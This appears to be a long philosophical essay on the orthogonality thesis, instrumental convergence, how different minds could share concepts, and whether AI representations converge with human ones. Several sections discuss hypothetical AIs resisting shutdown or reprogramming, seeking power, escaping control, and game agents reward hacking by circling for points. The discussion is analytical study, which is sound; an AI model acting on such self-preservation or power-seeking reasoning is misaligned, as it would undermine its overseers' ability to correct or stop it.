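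Dung replies with the case of a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but has no desire to do what is right. Philosophers who accept the link between judgement and motivation don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because they count motivation as part of what makes a judgement moral. On their view, a machine could likewise give a good explanation of why killing is wrong and then kill everyone, but it wouldn't have sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

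This reply works, but it moves the problem to the premise about knowledge. If genuine moral knowledge includes motivation, then great skill at prediction and planning may not be enough to acquire it. WorstFish is a small example of how the same judgement can serve opposite aims, since it uses Stockfish's accurate evaluation of moves to choose the worst one.

Bostrom makes a similar point using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still plan extremely well, for instance by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

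The philosopher Peter Railton's objection, which Dung also discusses, is about what is likely. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, a machine that developed broad intelligence would normally develop some moral sensitivity too. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. That is true, but Railton could reply that children seem to learn the two together, and that a machine might too.

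Dung thinks the main question is whether an agent needs particular goals to learn particular skills. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, suggests that it often does not. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward they can specify. Some video-game systems have even become expert at collecting points by circling endlessly instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether an agent trained on such arbitrary rewards could also learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

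### Would it stop to think?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument combines the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control with the claim that such machines could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but say that "intelligence" has a different sense in each. Escaping human control takes general intelligence like ours, and more of it, while a machine that could have any goal needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to whatever goal it has. They think that a machine with general intelligence would wonder why it was going round in circles for points, as a person probably would after a week of it.

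They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. The successor would become dangerous only if it could reason about things outside the game. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People often think this way. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may lose on purpose because the child's enjoyment matters more to them than the result.

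Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument about AI risk survives this criticism. It may survive because, as Dung argues, being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. AlphaGo+++ would have to know that stabbing people hurts them to predict their behavior well. It could also know that people consider this a reason not to stab them, but it would still need some goal that made it treat the pain as a reason.

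As Müller and Cannon point out, people reflect on their goals and change them. But people have many goals and can judge one by another. A gambler may give up gambling because he loves his children. An agent that cared only about winning at Go would have no other goal to judge that one by. The criticism is therefore much stronger for minds with many competing goals, which probably include every mind we know to have evolved.

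### Selection and competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible but argues that rivals might wipe it out, even if it had no reason to change its goal. When agents compete and improve themselves, according to the essay, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open have an advantage. A paperclip maker must also preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, which takes effort that a rival could put into getting ahead. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land and predicts that the winners will value intelligence for its own sake, though they need not be kind to humans.

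In a simpler version of the argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, AIs that use no resources to make paperclips gradually displace those that do. Suppose, using invented figures, that one population of machines doubles every year, while another, initially the same size, devotes 1 per cent of its output to paperclips and grows by a factor of 1.98 a year. After 100 years the paperclip makers are 37 per cent as numerous as the other machines, and after 500 years they are less than 1 per cent as numerous.

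But a patient paperclip maker would make no paperclips until it had won the competition. As Arbital notes, it could do scientific research "for now" because research would lead to more paperclips later. Until then it would behave just like a rival that valued growth for its own sake, so selection couldn't favour either over the other. The LessWrong essay accepts that this could work for a while, but doubts that such a petty goal would survive long reflection and repeated changes in how the agent understood the world. That may be right, but it is a claim about how minds change, which competition alone can't establish.

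The essay's evidence comes mostly from people. Natural selection rewarded humans for spreading their genes, yet some became monks, built particle colliders or ruined their lives over chess. The essay concludes that intelligence broadens crude goals into more abstract ones. These examples show that an intelligent creature's goals can move far from what selection rewarded. They are weaker evidence that goals move towards intelligence in particular, since neither prayer nor chess is mainly a way to become more intelligent.

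One commenter objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might also beat a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future. The author takes more seriously the possibility that a machine with a petty goal wins once, early on, and then suppresses every competitor. Keeping such control would require constant thought, as the essay says, but a machine could do that thinking in order to make paperclips.

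### Values from the start

Evolution may have tied intelligence to values early on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that living things had values long before they had much intelligence. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. An animal doesn't need to know anything about poison to spit out a bitter berry. The bitter taste makes it reject the berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal.

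Heylighen thinks intelligence cannot work without judgements of this kind. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves per turn, has 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard. A mind that tried to collect all the facts before evaluating them would never finish, so a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated, and that an agent with one rigid goal could not act intelligently in a complicated world.

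The reversed chess program faces the same 4 × 10^88 sequences. Like any chess program, it handles them by scoring positions along the way, but its scores are reversed. So the argument shows that an intelligent mind needs many working preferences, but not that they have to resemble ours. The selfmate gives Heylighen some support, because it shows that preferences suited to one aim may suit another badly. A mind with a very strange final goal would probably need a whole set of strange working preferences, and a source for them.

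Large language models get their goals from human writing. Heylighen argues that they absorb people's values along with their knowledge, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human bodies as raw material. He puts the probability of such a proposal at zero, which seems too confident. Human writing includes villains' speeches and swindlers' letters, and a model that can continue those has learned something about bad values too. Heylighen also warns that AI agents could develop values that conflict with ours if they had to compete to copy themselves.

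### Different goals, the same means

A machine that counts sand and a machine that makes paperclips have unrelated final goals, but each will achieve less if someone switches it off. Bostrom argues that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. These means include staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals, since an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people for the same reason. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other means that researchers have proposed, such as resources, information and greater intelligence, and suggests that many of them are forms of power.

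Philosophers disagree about how far instrumental convergence goes. According to Tarsney, Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. David Thorstad has examined the mathematical proofs that agents will seek power and thinks they don't show what people take them to show. Tarsney agrees that the proofs rely on quite specific assumptions about the agent's goals or situation, and tries to do without those assumptions.

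Having more options tends to be useful, whatever an agent wants. Tarsney imagines that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose the agent must choose between a left door that leads to outcome X and a right door that leads to a choice between Y and Z. Each outcome has a one in three chance of being the favourite, so the agent will choose the right door two times out of three.

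Survival usually gives an agent more options and takes none away, because the agent can choose to do nothing, and things will then go much as they would have if it had died. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose a lottery will send a traveller to one of three towns. The traveller can either rule out one town, leaving a 50 per cent chance of each of the others, or raise one town's chance to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. A traveller who dreads one town and likes the other two should rule out the dreaded one, which makes a good result certain instead of 80 per cent likely. A traveller who loves one town and dislikes the other two should raise its chance, because the first option would give it only 50 per cent. Neither choice gives more power to both travellers. Tarsney uses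 an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

Instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost unlimited power, because being able to bring about nearly anything would serve nearly any goal. It predicts much less about agents in a world crowded with other agents, where seeking power is risky and, as Tarsney notes, may require them to give up a quiet private life.

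Heylighen has a more practical objection. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, burrowing rodents and nesting birds, and would never finish. This is a good argument against trying to remove every obstacle, but an agent could still deal with the ones it foresees, just as a farmer mends a fence without foreseeing everything that could damage it.

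A sand-counting machine would probably repair itself, secure a supply of electricity, study the tides and resist anyone who tried to reprogram it. These behaviors resemble human ones, but the machine would engage in them only when they helped it count. Bostrom notes that software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so a sand counter with a reliable duplicate might readily give up its own electricity. His argument for survival also applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future. An agent that cared only about the next five minutes would have no reason to ensure that it survived beyond them.

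### A worker bee and an octopus

Animals also differ from people in what they put ahead of their own survival. We can describe the goals of a bee or an octopus without knowing what it is like to be one. Armstrong suggests testing informally for a goal by checking whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

Many of a worker honeybee's goals concern the colony. Workers rarely lay eggs and spend much of their lives feeding the queen's young. When a worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in its skin and she dies. This makes sense if her death helps save a nest full of relatives who share many of her genes, though it would puzzle someone who expected every agent to protect itself.

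Bostrom suggests that an intelligent social species might be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay, which looks like a rule against free-riding, though it need not involve resentment. If a species with a similar way of life became highly intelligent, its members might fully understand why humans want children and long lives but want neither themselves. They might regard the loss of the nest the way we regard death.

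Most octopuses live alone. In many species a female breeds only once, guards her eggs without eating, and dies at about the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. An intelligent species that lived like this might have no goals that involve friendship, reputation or bringing up children. It would still have some goals that humans could recognise. It would need food and shelter, and it would probably be curious about its surroundings, since a hunter that explores finds more to eat.

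## When two different minds can share a concept

A diver who studies crabs as a biologist and an intelligent octopus that hunts them would share at least part of a concept if they grouped the same animals together and had similar expectations of them, such as that crabs pinch. But the octopus might instead group crabs with everything else that hides under rocks, and the diver could not observe its thoughts directly to check.

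Philosophers have mostly approached this problem by asking whether we could understand what a stranger says. Ludwig Wittgenstein, Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson gave the best-known answers, and they disagree.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Many readers take this to mean that a lion's mind is too different from ours, and some find that claim absurd. *Understanding the Lion for Real* (Sandis, 2025) quotes a critic who suggests that Wittgenstein might have thought differently if he had watched some animals. If lions were too different from us to understand, we would have no hope of understanding aliens, with whom we share far less evolutionary history.

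Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, blames the confusion on people who read the sentence by itself. In an earlier manuscript, Wittgenstein added that the lion becomes an enigma to us through "a certain kind of behaviour". The remarks around it attack the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in their mind. On Schroeder's reading, the argument goes roughly like this:

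- If a lion could talk, it could tell us everything it was thinking.
- What puzzles us about lions is how they behave.
- Hearing a creature's thoughts does not necessarily make its behaviour less puzzling.
- Therefore we could hear everything a lion was thinking and still not understand it.

Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills the cubs. Hearing the lion say it was about to do so would hardly help us understand it.

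The philosopher Constantine Sandis also thinks that behaviour is the obstacle. As Whyte summarises his reading, we learn a creature's language by seeing how its words connect with what it does, and its place on the evolutionary tree doesn't matter. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, adds that the same difficulty arises between people. Wittgenstein wrote to his friend, the economist Piero Sraffa, in 1949 that some people can hardly understand each other because their whole lives are so different. He said nobody would expect them to understand each other if some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish.

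The trouble with this argument is that understanding comes in degrees. Sandis points out that one person can fully understand another in one respect and not at all in another, and that people with little in common can still talk about hunger or the weather. A zookeeper and a talking lion might both know what a zebra is, even if the keeper never understood the lion's attitude to cubs. Sandis also finds it bizarre to suppose that two creatures must share a way of life before they can begin to understand each other. So the lion illustrates how hard it is to understand a whole creature, but gives us little reason to think that we could share none of its concepts.

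Concepts are harder to share through messages to aliens. Whyte notes that these messages are static, so neither side can watch what the other does and correct a wrong guess. For example, the Arecibo message includes a human figure, but nobody will be there to point at a human to show what the figure represents.

### Quine's rabbit

Watching behaviour might not be enough either. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist working on a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees parts of one. It might also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

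The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to show that the word means the whole animal. But to ask the question, the linguist had to translate the local word for "same". If that word really means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is also the right answer about two rabbit parts. Quine argued that a translator can always save an odd translation of one word by changing the translations of others. His argument has three premises:

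- The only evidence for a translation is how speakers are disposed to use their words in circumstances that others can observe.
- More than one translation fits all of this evidence.
- Nothing beyond this evidence could make one translation right and another wrong.
- Therefore there is no fact about which translation is right.

Quine allowed that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but according to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he insisted that this choice has no objective basis. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, states Quine's conclusion as the claim that every language has indefinitely many equally correct interpretations that differ fundamentally. Nimtz adds that the claim doesn't depend on the story about the linguist, so a flaw in the story would not refute it.

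Noam Chomsky objected that every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists can often explain the same measurements in more than one way, but they don't conclude that there is no fact about what the world is like. Quine held that translation is different, because even all the truths of physics would leave the choice between translations open. But this assumes that nothing in a speaker's brain could favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part", and brain science might show that assumption to be false.

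Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must narrow down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear it. A baby who hears "rabbit" presumably already treats the animal as one thing. This makes Quine's problem much less troubling between humans, but it helps little when the speaker is an alien that may not favour the same meanings as a human baby.

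### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson was Quine's student, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how he developed Quine's story of the linguist. He accepted that rival interpretations would always remain. But he also argued that there is a limit to how foreign a language could seem to us:

- To have good grounds for calling some noises a language, we need grounds for thinking that the speakers are saying particular things.
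- We can find out what they are saying only by assuming that they are right about most ordinary matters.
- Anyone who has found out what some of the noises say has begun to translate them.
- Therefore we could never have good grounds for calling something a language while holding that none of it could be translated.

The second premise is Davidson's principle of charity. Suppose somebody says "blip" whenever it starts to rain. We can take "blip" to mean that it is raining only if we assume the speaker can tell when it is raining. If we thought the speaker was wrong about nearly everything, "blip" could mean anything.

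Davidson considered a possible counterexample to the argument. We might be able to translate a language spoken on Saturn, whose speakers could translate one spoken on Pluto, even though we could not understand Plutonian. He replied that we would have to rely on the Saturnians' word that they were translating Plutonian. If they seemed to say this, we might start to wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

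Thomas Nagel thought that this kind of argument confuses what exists with what we can recognise. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand much of what ordinary adults know about physics, however well it was explained. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to argue that no such knowledge was possible, but would be wrong.

Nagel's objection leaves Davidson's premises mostly intact but limits what follows from them. A wholly untranslatable signal may be a language even if we never have grounds to call it one, and we might even have indirect grounds. If aliens exchanged long bursts of radio noise and then built a bridge together from opposite banks, we would suspect that the noise contained instructions before we could translate any of it. Davidson could reply that we would already have guessed the topic, which is a start on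 translation, but we could guess that a conversation was about a bridge and still be far from understanding the engineering.

### Two models that make the same predictions

John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things and predict them equally well, but whose models may work quite differently inside. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains what he needs to express one of her concepts. This question is more limited, and it has a mathematical answer.

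Each model uses a latent variable, which is a quantity that the agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A doctor may explain a cough and a fever by an infection, for example. The symbols are:

- X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the data, such as this week's observations and next week's.
- Λ is a latent variable. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B.
- P(X₁, X₂) is the probability that a model gives to each possible combination of data. Alice and Bob agree on all of these probabilities.

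The first condition, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, is that the latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the two parts of the data. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition, redundancy, is that one can recover the latent variable from either part alone. There must be some rule f₁ that works it out from the first part and some rule f₂ that works it out from the second:

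Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any part of the gas, so the temperature is redundant. And for anyone who knows the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one corner are almost no help in predicting those in another. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant too, since many small patches of the picture reveal it. But it might not meet the first condition, because a bar can run from one patch into the next, so that seeing one patch helps predict the other even when the colour is known.

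Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and that both their latent variables meet the mediation condition. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Alice's variable can be "high" or "low". Fix any value of Bob's variable, and let q be the chance that Alice's is then "high". Alice's variable can be read from either part of the data, and the two readings always agree, so the chance that both are "high" is simply q. But Bob's variable makes the two parts independent, so the chance that both readings are "high" must also be q × q. Therefore

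q = q²

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Once Bob's value is fixed, Alice's variable is certainly "high" or certainly "low", so anyone who knows Bob's value can work out Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also explain this result as a flow of information. Anything that both parts of the data reveal must pass through Bob's variable, because nothing else connects them.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob may use a very unhelpful variable. He could memorise X₁, the first part of the data, and use that as Λ_B. This meets the mediation condition trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from being told X₁ again. Alice's variable must then be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have memorised X₂ instead, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from X₂ alone too.

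The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain much that Alice's leaves out. But if both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate both ways.

### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, though nobody knows this at first. Someone flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. Monday's flips are X₁ and Tuesday's are X₂. Alice's latent variable is the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads.

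The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn a lot about Tuesday's results from Monday's. After about 700 heads on Monday, they should expect about 700 on Tuesday. Once they know that the bias is 70 per cent, Monday's results don't change their prediction for Tuesday.

The coin's bias meets the redundancy condition only approximately. The number of heads in 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5, so either day will usually give between 671 and 729 heads. That is enough to estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points. Neither day's flips can determine it to ten decimal places, but both days give nearly the same estimate.

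Bob might think in odds instead, and say that heads is favoured by 7 to 3. That is equivalent to Alice's 70 per cent, because 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7. Or he might have no concept of bias and just remember every flip from Monday. Someone could still count the heads in his memory, divide by 1,000 and get close to Alice's figure.

The guarantee would fail with only five flips a day. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the coin favours one side by 70 to 30, but not which side. Most of the five flips will land on the less likely side about 16 per cent of the time. If Bob remembered only Monday's five flips, he would often be unable to work out Alice's variable, even though that variable would explain the connection between the two days as well as before.

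Wentworth and Lorell calculated the errors for a simpler variable, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. They measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. If every possible bias is equally likely, someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first 1,000. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The approximate version of the theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same variable.

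Many useful variables are not natural latents. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be read with certainty from each part of the data and explains everything that connects the parts. Temperature comes close to meeting this condition. Shared genes partly explain why the heights of fathers and sons are related, but they don't meet the condition, at least when the data are two heights, because nobody can work out the genes from one man's height.

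The theorem also doesn't refute Quine, although Wentworth and Lorell start from his problem. If Alice thinks "there is a rabbit" and Bob thinks "there are undetached rabbit parts", each can work out the other's thought perfectly. By the theorem's standard, this is a successful translation, but Quine would point out that it leaves open which of the two a speaker means. The difference may not matter much if sharing a concept means grouping the same things together and expecting the same of them.

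### Minds that predict different things

Humans and aliens might not predict the same observations. A bat hears echoes from a moth and a bird-watcher sees its wings, so at first there may be no shared X₁ and X₂ for the theorem to apply to. Instruments can help, since a scientist with a good microphone can learn to predict the echoes too. The theorem also doesn't require agreement about everything. A person and Atiyah's jellyfish might agree about the temperature of the sea in two places but disagree about fish.

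Differences in interests are harder to overcome. People constantly predict their neighbours' behaviour, and they use concepts such as honesty to explain how someone acts on different occasions. An octopus that lived alone might be clever enough to make these predictions but have no reason to try. The theorem would then not guarantee that the octopus had what it needed to understand honesty.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into parts, which Wentworth and Lorell usually picture as separate in time or space. Although this requirement seems modest, Atiyah supposed that his jellyfish lacked a similar ability. If the jellyfish really experienced the sea as one undivided whole, it would have no parts X₁ and X₂.

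The LessWrong post *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows that two agents can make almost the same predictions while their natural latents carry substantially different information. A later post, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, offers a partial remedy, using the example of an analyst who blends several models of share prices. If "market conditions" remains a natural latent however the analyst weights the models, then it is approximately natural in each of them. It would fail this test if one of the models produced random prices. Passing is a good sign that a concept doesn't depend on the exact probabilities one agent uses, but the test is demanding, and two minds that evolved on different planets might not even be blending the same models.

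The theorem establishes when translation is possible, but not whether a mind will form the concept. If Bob remembers 1,000 flips, his memory determines the proportion of heads, but he may never calculate it. Similarly, the number 1,679 determines its prime factors, but a recipient of the Arecibo message may never look for them. If the number were large enough, no known ordinary computer could find its factors in a reasonable time. A translation from an alien's variables to ours might exist but be just as hard to calculate. Two species can also agree about all the facts but give names to different groups, as with the primes in Whyte's Twin-Prime Earth.

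Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect different minds to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two parts of the data, so a mind with limited room for information will tend to use it. It also appears in each part of the data, so a mind that needs to cope with faulty senses will tend to rely on it. Wentworth and Lorell also mention signs of convergence in practice, including similarities between separately trained neural networks. These reasons are plausible, and the first somewhat resembles Minsky's argument that a mind doesn't have room to store whole scenes. But Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, without proof, and the reasons apply only to a mind that is trying to make the relevant predictions.

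Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, measures in bits how difficult it is to share a concept, and argues that sharing becomes much easier when two minds have had similar experiences and have already grouped them in similar ways. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn the concept from a few examples or a short description, because they already know about fruit. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to explain "horse" to an English speaker who is learning Chinese. Explaining it in a culture that has never encountered horses would require describing their anatomy and behaviour and comparing them with other animals. A shorter message, however, leaves the receiver with more to work out.

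Treating concept sharing as a matter of degree suits strange minds better than a simple yes or no. A bat might learn our concept of a moth easily, but our concept of a rainbow only with enormous difficulty. Hu also notes that concepts change as people learn more. Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later decided that they were one object, which we call Venus. Two species that share a concept might therefore stop sharing it when one of them makes a discovery.

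### Concepts that humans may be unable to form

Some concepts might be impossible for a given mind to form, however much effort it makes. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether there are ideas as basic as that of a question that humans can never form.

Wolpert thinks that mathematics, which people often expect to share with aliens, shows signs of our limits. "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols from a limited set. A proof is a finite sequence of such strings, and Wolpert says modern mathematical reasoning consists only of these sequences. Human language has the same form. It developed for purposes such as talking round a campfire, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also suited to describing everything that exists. He suggests that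 an ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might be equally impressed by how well they worked.

Wolpert's argument is about the form of mathematics, and the patients with aphasia who could calculate after losing their grammar were still writing rows of digits. Their cases therefore don't count against his argument, although they suggest that the brain does not treat mathematics as ordinary language.

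Wolpert also argues from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savannah. And every other species that has ever lived lacks some ability needed to understand the world fully, so we probably do too. He admits that this second argument is crude. One can make it precise with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if all n cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next will have it is

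(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Extrapolating from a billion species that all lack something gives humans about a one-in-a-billion chance of being an exception. But a million years ago, the same rule would have given the same odds against any species ever proving a theorem. Humans are not just another case like the others, because their language can express unlimited new meanings.

A defender of human abilities could go further and say that this kind of language is the last important step, because people, unlike paramecia, can combine symbols and add new ones whenever they need them. Wolpert replies with examples from mathematics in which there is no last step. No ordinary computer program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An imaginary machine with an "oracle" that instantly answered this question could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But it could not decide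 whether every machine of its own kind would stop, so a still more powerful machine is conceivable, and so on without end.

These machines show that a hierarchy of abilities could extend beyond ours, but nobody knows how to build an oracle, and doing so may be physically impossible. They are also awkward examples of ideas beyond human reach, because humans thought of them. Wolpert accepts this and says he is concerned with ideas we could not even describe. He makes a similar point about mathematics with infinitely long sentences. Logicians have studied it, but they define it in finite sentences, so in his view they can only refer to infinitely long sentences, not hold them in their minds.

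That seems too strict a test for having a concept. Nobody can hold all the whole numbers in mind, yet a child who knows how to keep counting has some grasp of them. According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein similarly held that understanding a number sequence means being able to continue it, without needing to have all of it in mind at once. If referring to something and reasoning correctly about it are enough for having a concept of it, then finite strings of symbols can express a good deal more than Wolpert allows.

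Wolpert's essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it might leave out something that would refute that argument. He compares his position to that of mathematicians after Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. They kept trusting their theorems because the mere possibility of a hidden contradiction is no reason to reject a proof. This defence is reasonable, but someone who trusts human mathematics can use the same reasoning, since the mere possibility of concepts beyond our reach is no reason to think any exist. Wolpert's case therefore depends on his evidence from evolution and from the form of mathematics, which is suggestive but not strong.

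Wolpert argues that we should care about ideas we cannot have because they might make a difference to things we can observe. Physicists treat some events as random and some constants of nature as arbitrary, and a more capable mind might be able to explain both. He suggests asking such a mind, which could be an alien, a descendant of ours or an AI system.

Even if we couldn't understand an alien's explanation, we could get good evidence that it had a concept we lacked by checking its predictions. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and most think that nothing determines the moment in advance. Suppose an alien wrote down beforehand the exact second when each of a hundred atoms would decay, and was right every time. The theorem about natural latents would not apply, because the alien's predictions would be better than ours. Davidson's argument would give us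 no reason to doubt that the alien knew something, since we could read the times it had written down. But we might have no way to learn the concept it was using.

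## How far the concepts of AI systems match human ones

Engineers have built AI systems that surpass people at some tasks, and researchers can read every number inside them. Some of these systems have one capacity without others that accompany it in people. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays without any language. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that it reliably beat top human players and the previous generation of chess programs. Chess is a narrow task, so AlphaZero is evidence about skill at planning, not about general intelligence.

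Early language models could write fluent English but were unreliable at arithmetic, the reverse of the men with aphasia in Varley's study, who could still calculate after losing their grammar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it got about a fifth of them wrong.

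That gap has closed. The leading models of late 2026 solve open research problems in mathematics.

Language models' ability to do mathematics is weak evidence that every intelligence will arrive at arithmetic, because the models learned from text in which people count, teach children to multiply and prove theorems. A student who learns algebra from a teacher might never have invented it alone. The models do show that a system can acquire mathematics without fingers, a childhood or an inherited sense of quantity.

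Two systems can give the same answers in different ways, so a model that solves human problems may not have human concepts. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare what happens inside both systems.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same object, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text might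 come to represent the beach in similar ways.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- A representation that has to serve many tasks must meet many requirements at once, and fewer representations meet all of them.
- Larger networks can express more, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one.
- Networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which stops large ones from developing needlessly complicated representations of their own.

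The point about simplicity resembles Minsky's claim that minds searching among simple processes will keep finding the same few ideas. The point about tasks might also apply to an octopus or an alien, but only as far as its tasks overlap with ours. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that steers a car may have little in common. The point about size depends on there being a single best representation, which is much of what the hypothesis is meant to establish.

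They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. Their learners are networks that work out which things tend to occur close together. Such a network ends up giving each pair of things a similarity that matches, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

- P(a) and P(b) are how often each thing occurs.
- P(a, b) is how often they occur together.

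Suppose red, orange and blue each appear in a tenth of all scenes. By chance, any two of them would appear together in 1 per cent of scenes. If red and orange appear together in 3 per cent, three times as often as chance predicts, their score is log 3, or about 1.1. If red and blue appear together in 1 per cent, their score is 0. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. The frequencies in the pictures and sentences must then be identical, so a network trained on either will place red nearer to orange than to blue.

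Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by which ones occur together gives roughly the same result for photographs as for text, and that this arrangement also matches how people perceive colours. This fits evidence that many blind adults know from language alone that red is closer to orange than to green.

Outside the idealised world, "a dog on a beach" describes millions of different photographs. Some information in pictures also can't be put into text, and some in text can't be put into pictures. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey belief in freedom of speech, or how a sentence could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. They suggest that how closely two networks can match is limited by how much information their inputs share.

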